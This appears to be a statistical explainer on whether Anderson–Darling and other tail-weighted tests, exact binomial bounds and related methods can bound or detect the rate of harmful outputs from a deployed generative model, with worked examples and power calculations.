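# Can Anderson–Darling and other tail-weighted tests bound how often a deployed generative model produces harmful output?

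## Harmful-output rates, severity scores, tests and bounds

A generative model is a program, such as a chatbot or image generator, that produces text or pictures in response to a prompt. Its output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. Developers usually check a model on a few hundred or a few thousand prompts before release. They then need to know how often harmful output will occur among the far larger number of outputs that users receive.

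Goodness-of-fit tests, which check whether a set of measurements could have come from a stated distribution, are one candidate tool. Two-sample tests compare two sets of measurements with each other. The Anderson–Darling test, which Theodore Anderson and Donald Darling introduced in 1952, is tail-weighted, meaning that differences at the extremes count for more than differences in the middle. Harmful outputs sit at an extreme, so tail-weighted tests are appealing. But detecting a difference at the extremes is not the same as putting an upper limit on how often harmful outputs occur.

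### The harmful-output rate

The harmful-output rate, p, is the probability that one output from the deployment distribution is harmful. The deployment distribution is the mix of prompts and sampled outputs that occurs in actual use. Both the prompt and the model's response to it are random.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies the probability that a model produces a harmful output for a fixed prompt. A judge (a classifier, a language model or a person) labels each sampled output 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability that a given query produces a given behaviour the "elicitation probability". Averaging the probability of harmful output over the prompts that arrive in deployment gives p, the overall rate of harmful output.

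Random sampling can lead a model to give harmful answers to requests it usually handles safely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next piece of text, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests received at least one harmful answer, so for most requests the rate of harmful answers was low but not zero.

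Even a low rate of harmful output matters when a model produces many outputs. At a million outputs a day, a rate of p = 10⁻⁶ means one harmful output a day on average, an example that Angell and colleagues also use. The chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%, on a given day and about 99.9% over a week. Jones and colleagues estimate that deployed language models receive billions of queries a day, so the same rate would produce thousands of harmful outputs daily. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers more than a billion users who keep AI agents running continuously, a scale at which even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures.

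### Severity scores and the tail

Many judges give a number instead of a yes or no. Call it a severity score, with higher meaning worse, and count an output as harmful when its score lies above a chosen threshold u. The distribution function F(x) is the share of outputs that score at most x. The harmful-output rate is whatever remains above the threshold:

p = 1 − F(u)

In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, 4.2% of the outputs of GPT-2, an old and unmitigated model, exceeded a toxicity score of 0.5, so F(0.5) is 0.958 and the rate on those test prompts is 0.042. Angell and colleagues used a judge that gives only the scores 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and they counted 0.75 and above as harmful. That rate is also 1 − F(0.5), because no score can fall between 0.5 and 0.75.

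Evaluators don't know F exactly for a deployed model, so they estimate it from a sample with the empirical distribution function, which gives the share of the sample at or below each value. Suppose a judge gives ten outputs the scores 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.71. The empirical distribution function F₁₀ then rises by a tenth at each score except 0.02, where it rises by two tenths because that score occurs twice.

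| x | Scores at or below x | F₁₀(x) | 1 − F₁₀(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.50 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |

The tail is the high end of the distribution, where few scores fall. An exceedance is a score above a high threshold, u. With u = 0.5, the sample has one exceedance, 0.71, which is 0.21 above the threshold. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses these distances above the threshold because their distribution describes the shape of the tail beyond it.

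With u = 0.8, none of the ten scores exceeds the threshold, so the estimated rate is zero. Ten scores are too few to estimate the rate at this threshold. A model that scores above 0.8 on one in twenty outputs would still produce no such score in a sample of ten about 60% of the time.

Zhou observes that almost every benchmark of safety or quality reports a mean. The ten scores above have a mean of 0.159, but so would ten outputs that all score exactly 0.159, nowhere near the threshold. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard score for image generators, compares only the means and covariances of image features, as though the features followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Chen's *What FID Hides* (2026) and *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) both point out that two quite different distributions can therefore have an FID of zero.

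### What a test returns

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a default claim that the data may contradict. In a two-sample test, the null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution. The evaluator computes a statistic that grows as the samples diverge, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest vertical gap between the two staircases. The evaluator then calculates the p-value, the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis were true. The p-value is unrelated to the rate p.

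One way to find the p-value is to pool the two samples, randomly reassign the labels "old model" and "new model", recompute the statistic, and repeat this hundreds of times. If the real labelling gives a larger gap than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the p-value is small. Chen calibrates a test for image generators this way, counting the real labelling as one of the shuffles so that the p-value is never zero.

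The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below a level fixed beforehand, usually 0.05. This level is the largest chance the evaluator will accept of rejecting the null hypothesis when the two distributions are the same. Power is the chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false, and it depends on how the distributions differ and on the sample sizes.

Statistical power is often low when harms are rare. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated the power of a comparison between a model that produces harmful output on 1% of prompts and one that does so on 0.5%. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, the power is 22.6%, so more than three in four such comparisons would show no significant difference even though one model produces harmful output twice as often. Raising the power to 80% takes about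 3,679 prompts per model.

A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence of sameness, as medical statisticians have long said. *Addressing Common Misuses and Pitfalls of P values in Biomedical Research* explains that a p-value is calculated by assuming the null hypothesis, so the result can count against that hypothesis but cannot establish it. *There was no difference (p = 0.079)* adds that the p-value gives no information about the risk of wrongly concluding that no difference exists, which may be much higher than the 5% that researchers conventionally tolerate for false alarms.

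Experiments with similar p-values can put very different bounds on an effect. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* gives two simulated examples, each comparing two treatments with average outcomes around 1,000 and each producing a p-value of about 0.6. With 50 subjects per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −30 to 50. With three subjects per group, it runs from −177 to 277. In most fields, a reader could conclude from the larger experiment that any effect is small, but could conclude very little from the smaller one.

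Rejecting the null hypothesis also doesn't show that the harmful-output rate has changed. Zhou notes that with a large enough sample, even a negligible drift becomes statistically significant. An update that changes the tone of a chatbot's harmless answers could shift the low scores and produce a tiny p-value without changing the harmful-output rate. To claim that two models are practically the same, Zhou requires the whole confidence interval for their difference to lie inside a tolerance chosen in advance. This is a sound way to argue for sameness, but it relies on confidence bounds rather than a p-value.

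### The exact binomial bound

A confidence bound here is an upper limit on a rate, computed from a sample. At 95% confidence, the procedure must give a limit at or above the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples, whatever the true rate is. The simplest procedure for the harmful-output rate is to count the harmful outputs in a sample.

Suppose an evaluator draws n independent outputs and the judge finds none harmful. Each output is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the rate, the smaller this chance. The upper limit U is the rate at which it has fallen to 5%:

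(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were above U, fewer than 5% of samples of n outputs would contain no harmful output. Taking logarithms of (1 − U)^n = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small U, ln(1 − U) ≈ −U, so U ≈ 3/n.

This approximation is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, took it from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and urged surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero to use it. In the published series of keyhole operations they examined, no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury, but the upper limit on that risk still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the number of patients in the series.

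For a generative model that produces a million outputs a day, the limits are as follows.

| Clean outputs, n | Exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n) | 3/n | Harmful outputs a day still compatible with the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.994% (1 in 101) | 1% | about 9,900 |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% (1 in 3,339) | 0.03% | about 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002996% (1 in 334,000) | 0.0003% | about 3 |

If a sample as large as a day's traffic contains no harmful outputs, the 95% upper bound on the harmful-output rate still allows an average of three a day. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁶ requires about three million outputs with none harmful, and each further tenfold reduction requires ten times as many.

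When failures do occur, the general Clopper–Pearson bound applies. It is the failure rate at which a count no higher than the one observed would have a 5% probability. One failure gives roughly 4.7/n and two give roughly 6.3/n. Published figures also vary with convention. Nazeri and colleagues compute a two-sided interval, which splits the permitted error between an upper and a lower limit, so their upper limit for a sample with no failures is about 3.7/n at 95% confidence.

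Bounding one model's rate often takes far fewer samples than comparing two models. By Kaur's figures, 299 clean outputs are enough to exclude a rate of 1% at 95% confidence, but telling 1% from 0.5% with reasonable power takes 3,679 outputs per model. At lower rates, both tasks need many more. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a language model before and after extra training meant to stop it from writing a particular security flaw. Two thousand sampled answers from each version typically contained no failures, which puts each rate below about 0.15% but doesn't show whether the training helped. Finding that out took a few hundred thousand samples. They write that "zero is not a rate" and list published evaluations that report zeros. One of these found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's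 o4-mini. If those runs were independent, the upper limit on the rate is about 0.11%, or one in 935.

The exact binomial bound is the baseline for judging more complex methods. It assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution and uses only whether each score falls above or below the threshold. Ten thousand outputs that all score near zero therefore get the same upper bound as ten thousand that include hundreds just below the threshold and none above it. A tail-weighted statistic is sensitive to these near misses, and it would be useful if it could use them to give a smaller upper bound from the same number of outputs. That requires some reason to think that scores below the threshold carry information about the rate above it.

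### The conditions behind the bound

The outputs must be independent. Benchmark prompts often share a template or a topic, so their outcomes tend to be correlated, and n then overstates the information in the sample by a factor called the design effect. The evaluator must also fix n in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the same formula to false alarms from detectors of AI-written text, warns that an auditor who uses the results to decide when to stop needs a sequential procedure instead.

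The outputs must come from the deployment distribution, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. Kaur argues that this condition cannot be dropped. If all the harm comes from one kind of prompt that is very rare in the test set but makes up nearly all real traffic, a clean test, however large, is compatible with a deployed model that is harmful almost all the time. A limit computed from test prompts therefore applies to deployment only under a further assumption linking the two. Similarly, ten thousand clean answers to a single prompt bound the rate of harmful output only for that prompt.

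Finally, the judge must be accurate, because the bound applies to the rate of outputs it flags as harmful. If it misses half of the harmful outputs and flags no harmless ones, the true rate is twice the flagged rate.

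## Theory: which tail differences the Anderson–Darling statistic detects

Unlike the exact binomial bound, the Anderson–Darling statistic uses how high every score is. In its basic form, it compares a sample of n scores with a reference distribution that the evaluator treats as known, such as the scores in a very large archive of outputs from the previous version of a model. How useful it is for rare harms depends on how much a few extreme scores can change the statistic.

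### The statistic and its weight

Let F be the distribution function of the reference and Fₙ the empirical distribution function of the sample. The statistic is

A² = n ∫ [Fₙ(x) − F(x)]² / (F(x)[1 − F(x)]) dF(x)

At each score x, the formula squares the gap between the two functions and divides by F(1 − F). Integrating over dF averages the result over the reference distribution, so a range of scores that holds 1% of the reference outputs has 1% of the weight in that average. Because the gap is squared, a new model with fewer high scores than the reference raises A² just as one with more does.

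Dividing by F(1 − F) corrects for the shrinking gap between Fₙ and F in the tails. The gap must shrink there because both functions reach 0 at one end and 1 at the other, as Stephens (1979) explains in *The Anderson-Darling Statistic*. If the sample comes from F, the variance of Fₙ(x) is F(x)[1 − F(x)]/n, so the weight 1/(F(1 − F)) is inversely proportional to the variance. The weight is 4 at the median, about 101 where F = 0.99, and about a million where F = 1 − 10⁻⁶.

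These large weights only put the gaps at all scores on the same scale. When the null hypothesis is true, the weighted squared gap, multiplied by n, averages exactly 1 at every score. A² therefore also averages 1, and the top 1% of the reference distribution contributes 1% of that average. In the older, unweighted Cramér–von Mises statistic, the top 1% contributes about 0.03%. *A Test of Goodness of Fit* (Anderson and Darling, 1954) describes the test as sensitive to discrepancies "at the tails of the distribution rather than near the median". That description is fair in comparison with the unweighted statistics, but the most extreme millionth of the reference distribution still contributes only a millionth of the average A².

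To compute the statistic, the evaluator replaces each score by its position in the reference distribution, z = F(x), and sorts the positions from lowest to highest. The integral then becomes a sum:

A² = −n − (1/n) Σ (2i − 1)[ln zᵢ + ln(1 − zₙ₊₁₋ᵢ)], with i running from 1 to n

Suppose five outputs have evenly spaced positions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the highest then moves to 1 − 10⁻⁶, which only one reference output in a million reaches.

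| i | zᵢ, even sample | Term in the sum | zᵢ, one outlier | Term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −4.605 | 0.1 | −16.118 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −7.224 | 0.3 | −7.224 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −6.931 | 0.5 | −6.931 |
| 4 | 0.7 | −4.993 | 0.7 | −4.993 |
| 5 | 0.9 | −1.896 | 0.999999 | −0.948 |
| A² | | 0.13 | | 2.24 |

At the 5% level, an evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when A² exceeds 2.492. This critical value applies to every continuous F because, under the null hypothesis, the positions z are always uniform between 0 and 1. It comes from large-sample theory, but Stephens reports that for practical purposes it holds for samples larger than five, so it should be close enough here.

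The second sample's statistic is below the critical value of 2.492, so the test doesn't reject, even though five ordinary outputs would include one this extreme only about five times in a million. The outlier affects the statistic through ln(1 − z), which grows slowly in magnitude as z approaches 1. The formula also divides that logarithm by n, so in a sample of 10,000 the same outlier would add almost nothing.

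### When the reference curve is fitted to the sample

The value 2.492 applies only if F is fully specified before the evaluator looks at the sample. Often the evaluator specifies only a family for F, such as the normal distributions, and estimates the mean and standard deviation from the same scores the test uses. The fitted curve then lies closer to the sample than the true curve would, which makes A² smaller.

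Stephens tests the weights of 11 men, most of them between 148 and 195 pounds and one at 236. Against a normal curve with the sample's own mean and standard deviation, A² is 0.947. That would be below average for a fully specified reference, but when both parameters are estimated, the 5% critical value is only about 0.75. A small-sample correction raises A² to 1.029, which is significant at roughly the 1% level. An evaluator who estimated both parameters but used 2.492, the 5% critical value for a fully specified reference, would almost never reject. Stephens also finds that estimating parameters narrows the differences in power between A² and related statistics, which removes some of the advantage of tail weighting.

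### Three related statistics

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic takes the largest gap instead of averaging:

D = max |Fₙ(x) − F(x)|

In large samples, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects at the 5% level when D, the largest gap between the empirical and hypothesized distribution functions, exceeds 1.358/√n. Gaps due to chance tend to be widest near the median, so the critical value mostly reflects sampling variation there, and the test can miss a small but meaningful gap in the tail.

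The variance-weighted Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic divides each gap by its standard deviation before taking the largest:

K = max √n |Fₙ(x) − F(x)| / √(F(x)[1 − F(x)])

Anderson and Darling also proposed the weighted Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, in 1952. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud (2012), in *Weighted Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*, worked out its large-sample distribution for applications including financial crashes and floods. They search for the largest weighted gap only between F = 1/(n + 1) and F = n/(n + 1), roughly the range the sample is expected to cover. The 5% critical value then rises very slowly with n, from 3.439 for a thousand observations to 3.529 for ten thousand and 3.651 for a million.

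Dividing by the standard deviation works well when the gap is roughly Gaussian, which it isn't at the end of the sample. *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation* (Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman, 2013) shows how much this matters for the version without a cutoff. With 100 observations and a 1% level, the lowest observation produces a value of 10 or more about 1% of the time by chance, so the critical value must exceed 10. A sample with half of its observations in the lowest quarter of the reference distribution would not reach that value, even though it departs from the reference by 5.8 standard deviations.

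The Berk–Jones statistic replaces standard deviations with exact probabilities. For the i-th highest output, at position z, the evaluator asks how often n ordinary outputs would include at least i at or beyond that point. This is a binomial probability. The test does the same in the other direction and at every other place in the ordering, and the statistic is the smallest probability found. Small values indicate a bad fit. Moscovich and colleagues call this the exact form, to distinguish it from an approximation that Berk and Jones offered in 1979, when computing such probabilities was harder:

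R = max { Fₙ ln(Fₙ/F) + (1 − Fₙ) ln[(1 − Fₙ)/(1 − F)] }

The approximation became better known than the original. *Goodness-of-fit tests via phi-divergences* (Jager and Wellner, 2007) places it in the same family as the variance-weighted Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and shows that each member can be inverted to give a confidence band for F. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (2026) offers Berk–Jones bands as an option for model evaluation because they are typically tighter in the tails.

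### How many outliers each statistic needs

Suppose a share e of a new model's outputs scores at a point that only a share d of reference outputs reaches, and that the rest of its outputs follow the reference exactly. Write t for position in the reference distribution. Below the outliers, at t < 1 − d, the new model's distribution function is (1 − e)t, so the gap is et. Beyond them the gap is e(1 − t). The expected increase in A² is therefore

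n e² [ ∫ t/(1 − t) dt from 0 to 1 − d + ∫ (1 − t)/t dt from 1 − d to 1 ]

The first integral is ln(1/d) − 1 + d. The second is about d²/2. For small d, the increase is

n e² (ln(1/d) − 1)

With n = 10,000 and d = 10⁻⁶, ln(1/d) − 1 is 12.82. If k of the outputs are outliers, e = k/n and the increase is 12.82 k²/10,000. The statistic averages 1 without outliers, so they must add 1.492 to bring its expected value to 2.492, which takes k = 34. Adding the full 2.492 would take k = 44.

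For Kolmogorov–Smirnov, the gap just below the outliers is e, which reaches 1.358/√n at 136 outliers. For the variance-weighted version with its cutoff near 1/n, the value at the cutoff is the number of outputs beyond it minus the one expected there. This value first exceeds 3.529 at five outputs, where it equals 4.

The chance that 10,000 ordinary outputs include at least one beyond this point is 1%. That is not significant under Berk–Jones, because the statistic searches the whole ordering in both directions and so needs a much stricter critical value. A theorem in Moscovich and colleagues gives this value as x/(2 ln n ln ln n), where 1 − e⁻²ˣ = 0.05. For n = 10,000 it is about 0.0006. One outlier is therefore enough only if d is below about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Two are enough at d = 10⁻⁶, because ordinary outputs would produce two or more with probability 0.00005. The theorem is a large-sample approximation,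 but the critical value would have to be wrong by a factor of more than ten to change the number of outliers needed at d = 10⁻⁶.

| Statistic | Outliers needed among 10,000 outputs, d = 10⁻⁶ | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 136 | 1.36% |
| Anderson–Darling | 34 | 0.34% |
| Variance-weighted Kolmogorov–Smirnov, with cutoff | about 5 | 0.05% |
| Berk–Jones | 2 | 0.02% |
| Count above a threshold fixed in advance | 1 | 0.01% |

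The last row shows the simplest method. An evaluator who chose the threshold beforehand has to consider only the 1% chance that any ordinary output falls beyond it, and can reject on a single outlier. Berk–Jones requires a second outlier because it doesn't use a threshold chosen beforehand.

The first two rows are not quite comparable because the tests have different power at those counts. With 136 outliers, Kolmogorov–Smirnov is practically certain to reject. With 34, the Anderson–Darling statistic equals its critical value on average, but the test rejects only a little over a third of the time because the statistic's distribution is skewed. Kolmogorov–Smirnov needs about 100 outliers to reject that often. With 44 outliers, Anderson–Darling rejects roughly five times in six, and Kolmogorov–Smirnov needs about 130 to match it. At equal power, Kolmogorov–Smirnov therefore needs about three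 times as many outliers as Anderson–Darling, rather than the four times implied by the first two rows.

Moving outliers deeper into the tail helps the Anderson–Darling test surprisingly little. If they were a million times more extreme, at d = 10⁻¹², the number needed would fall only from 34 to 24. This insensitivity is an advantage when d is poorly known, as it usually is, because estimating a one-in-a-million position takes an archive of many millions of scores. If d were really 10⁻⁵, the Anderson–Darling figure would rise only from 34 to 38. The Berk–Jones figure would also change little in absolute terms, from two to three, but that result depends entirely on a few positions at the far end of the reference distribution, where the archive has the fewest scores.

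### The detectable rate shrinks like 1/√n

Solving for e gives the share of outliers at which the expected Anderson–Darling statistic reaches its critical value:

e ≈ √(1.492 / (n[ln(1/d) − 1]))

Increasing the sample size a hundredfold lowers this share only tenfold. In a sample of a million, with d still 10⁻⁶, the share is 0.034%, or about 341 outliers. Berk–Jones would need about seven outputs beyond that point, including the one expected under the reference distribution.

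Safety evaluations usually concern rates much lower than 0.34%. The Anderson–Darling test would need about 12 million outputs to detect outliers of this kind at a rate of one in 10,000. By the rule of three, a sample of 30,000 with no such outliers rules out a rate that high at 95% confidence. Bounding a rate is a different task from detecting a change, but a test that needs about 400 times as many outputs is poorly suited to finding rare problems.

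The negligible drifts that Zhou warns about can easily produce the same effect. If the scores are normally distributed, moving every score up by 1.8% of a standard deviation raises the expected A² as much as 34 one-in-a-million outputs among 10,000 would. The Anderson–Darling test is very good at detecting such shifts. The entry *Anderson-Darling statistic* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives its efficiency against a small normal shift as 0.96, where 1 is the best any test can do, and describes it as optimal against the corresponding shift of a logistic distribution. So a significant result from a large sample more likely reflects a slight change in ordinary outputs than a new cluster of terrible ones, unless the ordinary outputs have hardly changed.

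### What heavier weights cost

If the Anderson–Darling weight is too weak for rare harms, switching to a heavier one can make the test inefficient. Lockhart (1991) proved this in *Overweight Tails are Inefficient* for statistics whose value depends almost entirely on a vanishing fraction of the observations, those at the extremes. The theorem concerns "contiguous alternatives", which are differences that shrink as the sample grows, at just the rate that keeps them hard to detect. Against the usual differences of this type, such statistics have zero relative efficiency: as the sample grows, they use a vanishing share of the information that a good test would use. Lockhart's examples include the variance-weighted Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic but not the ordinary Anderson–Darling statistic, which averages over the whole distribution.

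Ćmiel, Inglot and Ledwina (2019), in *Intermediate efficiency of some weighted goodness-of-fit statistics*, derived how many more observations Kolmogorov–Smirnov needs to match weighted tests when the significance level becomes stricter as the sample grows. For a tight cluster of outliers at d = 10⁻⁶, their formula gives a ratio of (ln(1/d) − 1)/2, so Kolmogorov–Smirnov needs about 6.4 times as many observations as Anderson–Darling. Since the detectable rate is proportional to 1/√n, Anderson–Darling needs about 2.5 times fewer outliers in a sample of fixed size, which roughly agrees with its threefold advantage at the 5% level. The ratio doesn't depend on n, so Anderson–Darling improves no faster than Kolmogorov–Smirnov as outputs accumulate.

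Ćmiel and colleagues confirm Lockhart's conclusion about the variance-weighted statistic without a cutoff when the differences have light tails. Its efficiency relative to Kolmogorov–Smirnov is zero, and in their simulations of shifted, stretched and contaminated normal samples it needed a huge number of observations to reach high power. When they simulated differences with heavy tails, however, the variance-weighted statistic did very well, Kolmogorov–Smirnov did very badly, and the results for ordinary Anderson–Darling were "not impressive in comparison". A version that ignores only a tiny part of the distribution at its extremes did reasonably well on both kinds of difference. *The asymptotic distribution of weighted empirical distribution functions* shows the same trade-off for still heavier weights, which make a test sensitive only in the extreme tails, where tests with lighter weights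 are insensitive.

Lockhart's theorem and the outlier counts are compatible because they describe different sample sizes. The theorem concerns samples large enough for the tail to contain a fair number of ordinary outputs, which for d = 10⁻⁶ means many millions of outputs. A sample of 10,000 has on average 0.01 ordinary outputs in that tail, so two outputs there are already strong evidence of a tail difference, and a statistic that concentrates on the extremes should respond to them.

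Simulations at this scale support that reading. Moscovich and colleagues drew samples of 1,000 and 10,000 from a normal distribution, shifted a small fraction of the observations upwards, and compared four one-sided statistics. When the shifted fraction was relatively large and the shift slight, the sum of the observations was best. When very few observations moved a long way, the case closest to rare harmful output, a one-sided form of the variance-weighted statistic was best and the highest observation was a close second. Berk–Jones was best in between. They did not include ordinary Anderson–Darling in these simulations. In a separate comparison with 100 observations, Anderson–Darling was better than Berk–Jones at detecting a change in the mean but worse at detecting a change in the variance, which affects the tails more.

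Jager and Wellner acknowledge that weakness against differences in the middle of the distribution may be the "Achilles heel" of the Berk–Jones family, but this may not matter to an evaluator who cares only about harmful outputs. Anderson–Darling is a good general check on whether a model has changed, while Berk–Jones or a simple count is better for detecting a few extreme outputs. All the critical values, like the exact binomial bound, assume independent outputs.

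### Two samples and the loss of distance

An evaluator often has no known reference distribution, only one sample from the old model and one from the new. The two-sample Anderson–Darling statistic compares the two empirical distribution functions and takes its weight from the pooled sample. With n₁ and n₂ outputs, N in total, and H for the pooled distribution function, it is

A² = (n₁n₂/N) ∫ [Fₙ₁(x) − Gₙ₂(x)]² / (H(x)[1 − H(x)]) dH(x)

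Stephens describes the Anderson–Darling test for comparing samples as essentially a rank test. It uses only the order of the pooled scores, so if the highest score is 0.71, replacing it with 0.99 leaves A² unchanged.

This removes the quantity d from the problem. However extreme the outliers are, the pooled sample shows only that they came out on top. With n outputs from each model and a share e of the new model's outputs above everything else, the expected increase is approximately

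(n/2) e² (ln(2/e) − ½)

The logarithm now contains the share e instead of the tail probability. With 10,000 outputs from each model, the expected statistic reaches 2.492 at about 77 outliers, compared with 34 when the evaluator knew the reference distribution. Making the outliers more severe cannot reduce the number needed.

A test that uses only ranks can detect a difference with fewer outliers. If the two models behaved identically, the six highest scores in the pool would all come from the same model only about 3% of the time. An evaluator who decided in advance to look at the top six could therefore reject the hypothesis of identical behavior at the 5% level with six outliers. The two-sample Anderson–Darling test needs many more because its statistic sums differences over all 20,000 ranks.

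### Ties and coarse judge scores

The theory so far assumes that scores are continuous, so no two outputs tie. But many judges use only a few distinct scores. The judge in Angell and colleagues' study of tail risks used five, and most outputs of a well-behaved model will receive the lowest. The one-sample formula fails with such scores because an output at the top of the scale has z = 1, which makes ln(1 − z) infinite.

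Fritz Scholz and Michael Stephens published a version of the test in 1987 that compares several samples and allows ties. *Anderson-Darling k-Sample Test* (Kloppenborg and Borlik, 2019) gives its formula. The Scholz–Stephens version assigns tied outputs a midrank, the average of the ranks they would have if they differed slightly. SciPy, a widely used scientific Python library, applies this version by default.

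The midrank formula takes a squared gap at each distinct score, divides it by a variance term, and multiplies it by the share of all outputs that have that score. When nearly all outputs have the same harmless score, that last step can bury the tail. Consider two models with 10,000 outputs each:

| Judge score | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 90 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |

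The new model has ten outputs at the worst score and the old model has none. If both produced such outputs at the same rate, all ten would come from the same model only about 0.2% of the time. Yet the midrank statistic is about 0.009, which indicates an almost perfect match. It is this small because the models agree at score 0, which carries 99% of the weight, while the worst score carries 0.05%. Recomputing the p-value by shuffling the labels would not help, because the statistic would still be tiny. An evaluator with a coarse judge should compare the counts at the harmful scores directly.

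### Binary labels leave no tail to weight

The extreme case of a coarse judge is one that labels each output harmful or harmless. There are then only two distinct scores. In the midrank formula, the squared gap divided by its variance term turns out to be the same at both, and the two shares by which the formula multiplies them add up to 1. What remains is

A² = [(N − 1)/N] × (p₁ − p₂)² / (p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

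where p₁ and p₂ are the observed shares of harmful outputs and p is the share in the pooled sample. Apart from the factor (N − 1)/N, which is practically 1, this is Pearson's chi-square statistic for comparing two proportions, a standard method since the early twentieth century. The weight 1/(H(1 − H)) has become the ordinary variance of a proportion. A binary label contains no information about how bad an output is, so the Anderson–Darling statistic has no extremes to emphasise and nothing to add to a count.

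The Anderson–Darling statistic's usual critical value, 2.492, is also wrong here. When the two rates are equal, the chi-square statistic exceeds it about 11% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The correct large-sample value is 3.841, but even that is unreliable when harmful outputs are few. If the old model produces no harmful outputs in 10,000 and the new model produces three, A² is about 3.0, and a test that used 2.492 would find a difference. But if the models were equally safe, all three harmful outputs would come from the same model a quarter of the time. When all the harmful outputs come from one model, an exact test on the counts needs at least six of them to reject equality at the 5% level.

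## Theory: what a test result implies about the failure rate

If an evaluator tests 10,000 outputs from a new model against a reference distribution and doesn't reject the null hypothesis, that result alone puts no limit on the harmful-output rate.

The test may have had too little power. If ten of the 10,000 outputs score at a point that only one reference output in a million reaches, they raise the expected Anderson–Darling statistic by about 0.13 (12.82 × 10²/10,000). The statistic averages 1 when the outputs follow the reference distribution, and the test rejects only when it exceeds 2.492, so a sample with ten terrible outputs passes almost as often as one with none.

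The reference may also contain the same failures. If the old and new models both produce harmful output 1% of the time and their scores otherwise have the same distribution, the null hypothesis is true. A test at the 5% level will then pass the new model 95% of the time, however many outputs the evaluator collects.

### The n-sample power limit

A better test would notice ten terrible outputs, but no test can notice failures that the sample doesn't contain. Let P be the reference model's output distribution. Suppose the new model follows P except that a random share e of its outputs comes from a distribution B of harmful outputs:

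Q = (1 − e)P + eB

Among n independent outputs from Q, the chance that none comes from B is (1 − e)ⁿ. Such a sample has exactly the same distribution as n outputs from P, so a test at level a rejects with probability at most a. In all other cases, the best imaginable test would always reject. Therefore

power ≤ a(1 − e)ⁿ + 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ ≤ a + 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

For n = 10,000 outputs and a failure rate of e = 10⁻⁶, 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ is about 0.01. A test at the 5% level therefore has power of at most about 0.06, only slightly more than the 0.05 from rejecting at random 5% of the time. With the same n, the limit rises to 0.14 at e = 10⁻⁵ and 0.65 at e = 10⁻⁴. Reaching 80% power requires n × e to be at least 1.56, or about 1.6 million outputs when e = 10⁻⁶.

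The proof doesn't assume a particular test statistic, so the same limit applies whether the test uses severity scores, the full text of the outputs or any weighting of the tail.

*On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) studies total variation distance, which underlies this limit. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Rejection is an event, so a test's power can exceed its level by at most the distance between the distributions of n outputs from P and n outputs from Q. For one output, the distance is at most e. The paper uses a known rule that if the distance is x, adding an independent draw with distance y makes it at most x + y − xy, which equals 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). Applying this rule across n outputs again gives 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

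If P never produces harmful output, a simple count attains this distance. With a perfect judge, an evaluator who rejects whenever the judge flags an output has no false alarms and has power 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. One of Kontorovich's examples has this form with e = 1/n, where the distance is always above 0.63.

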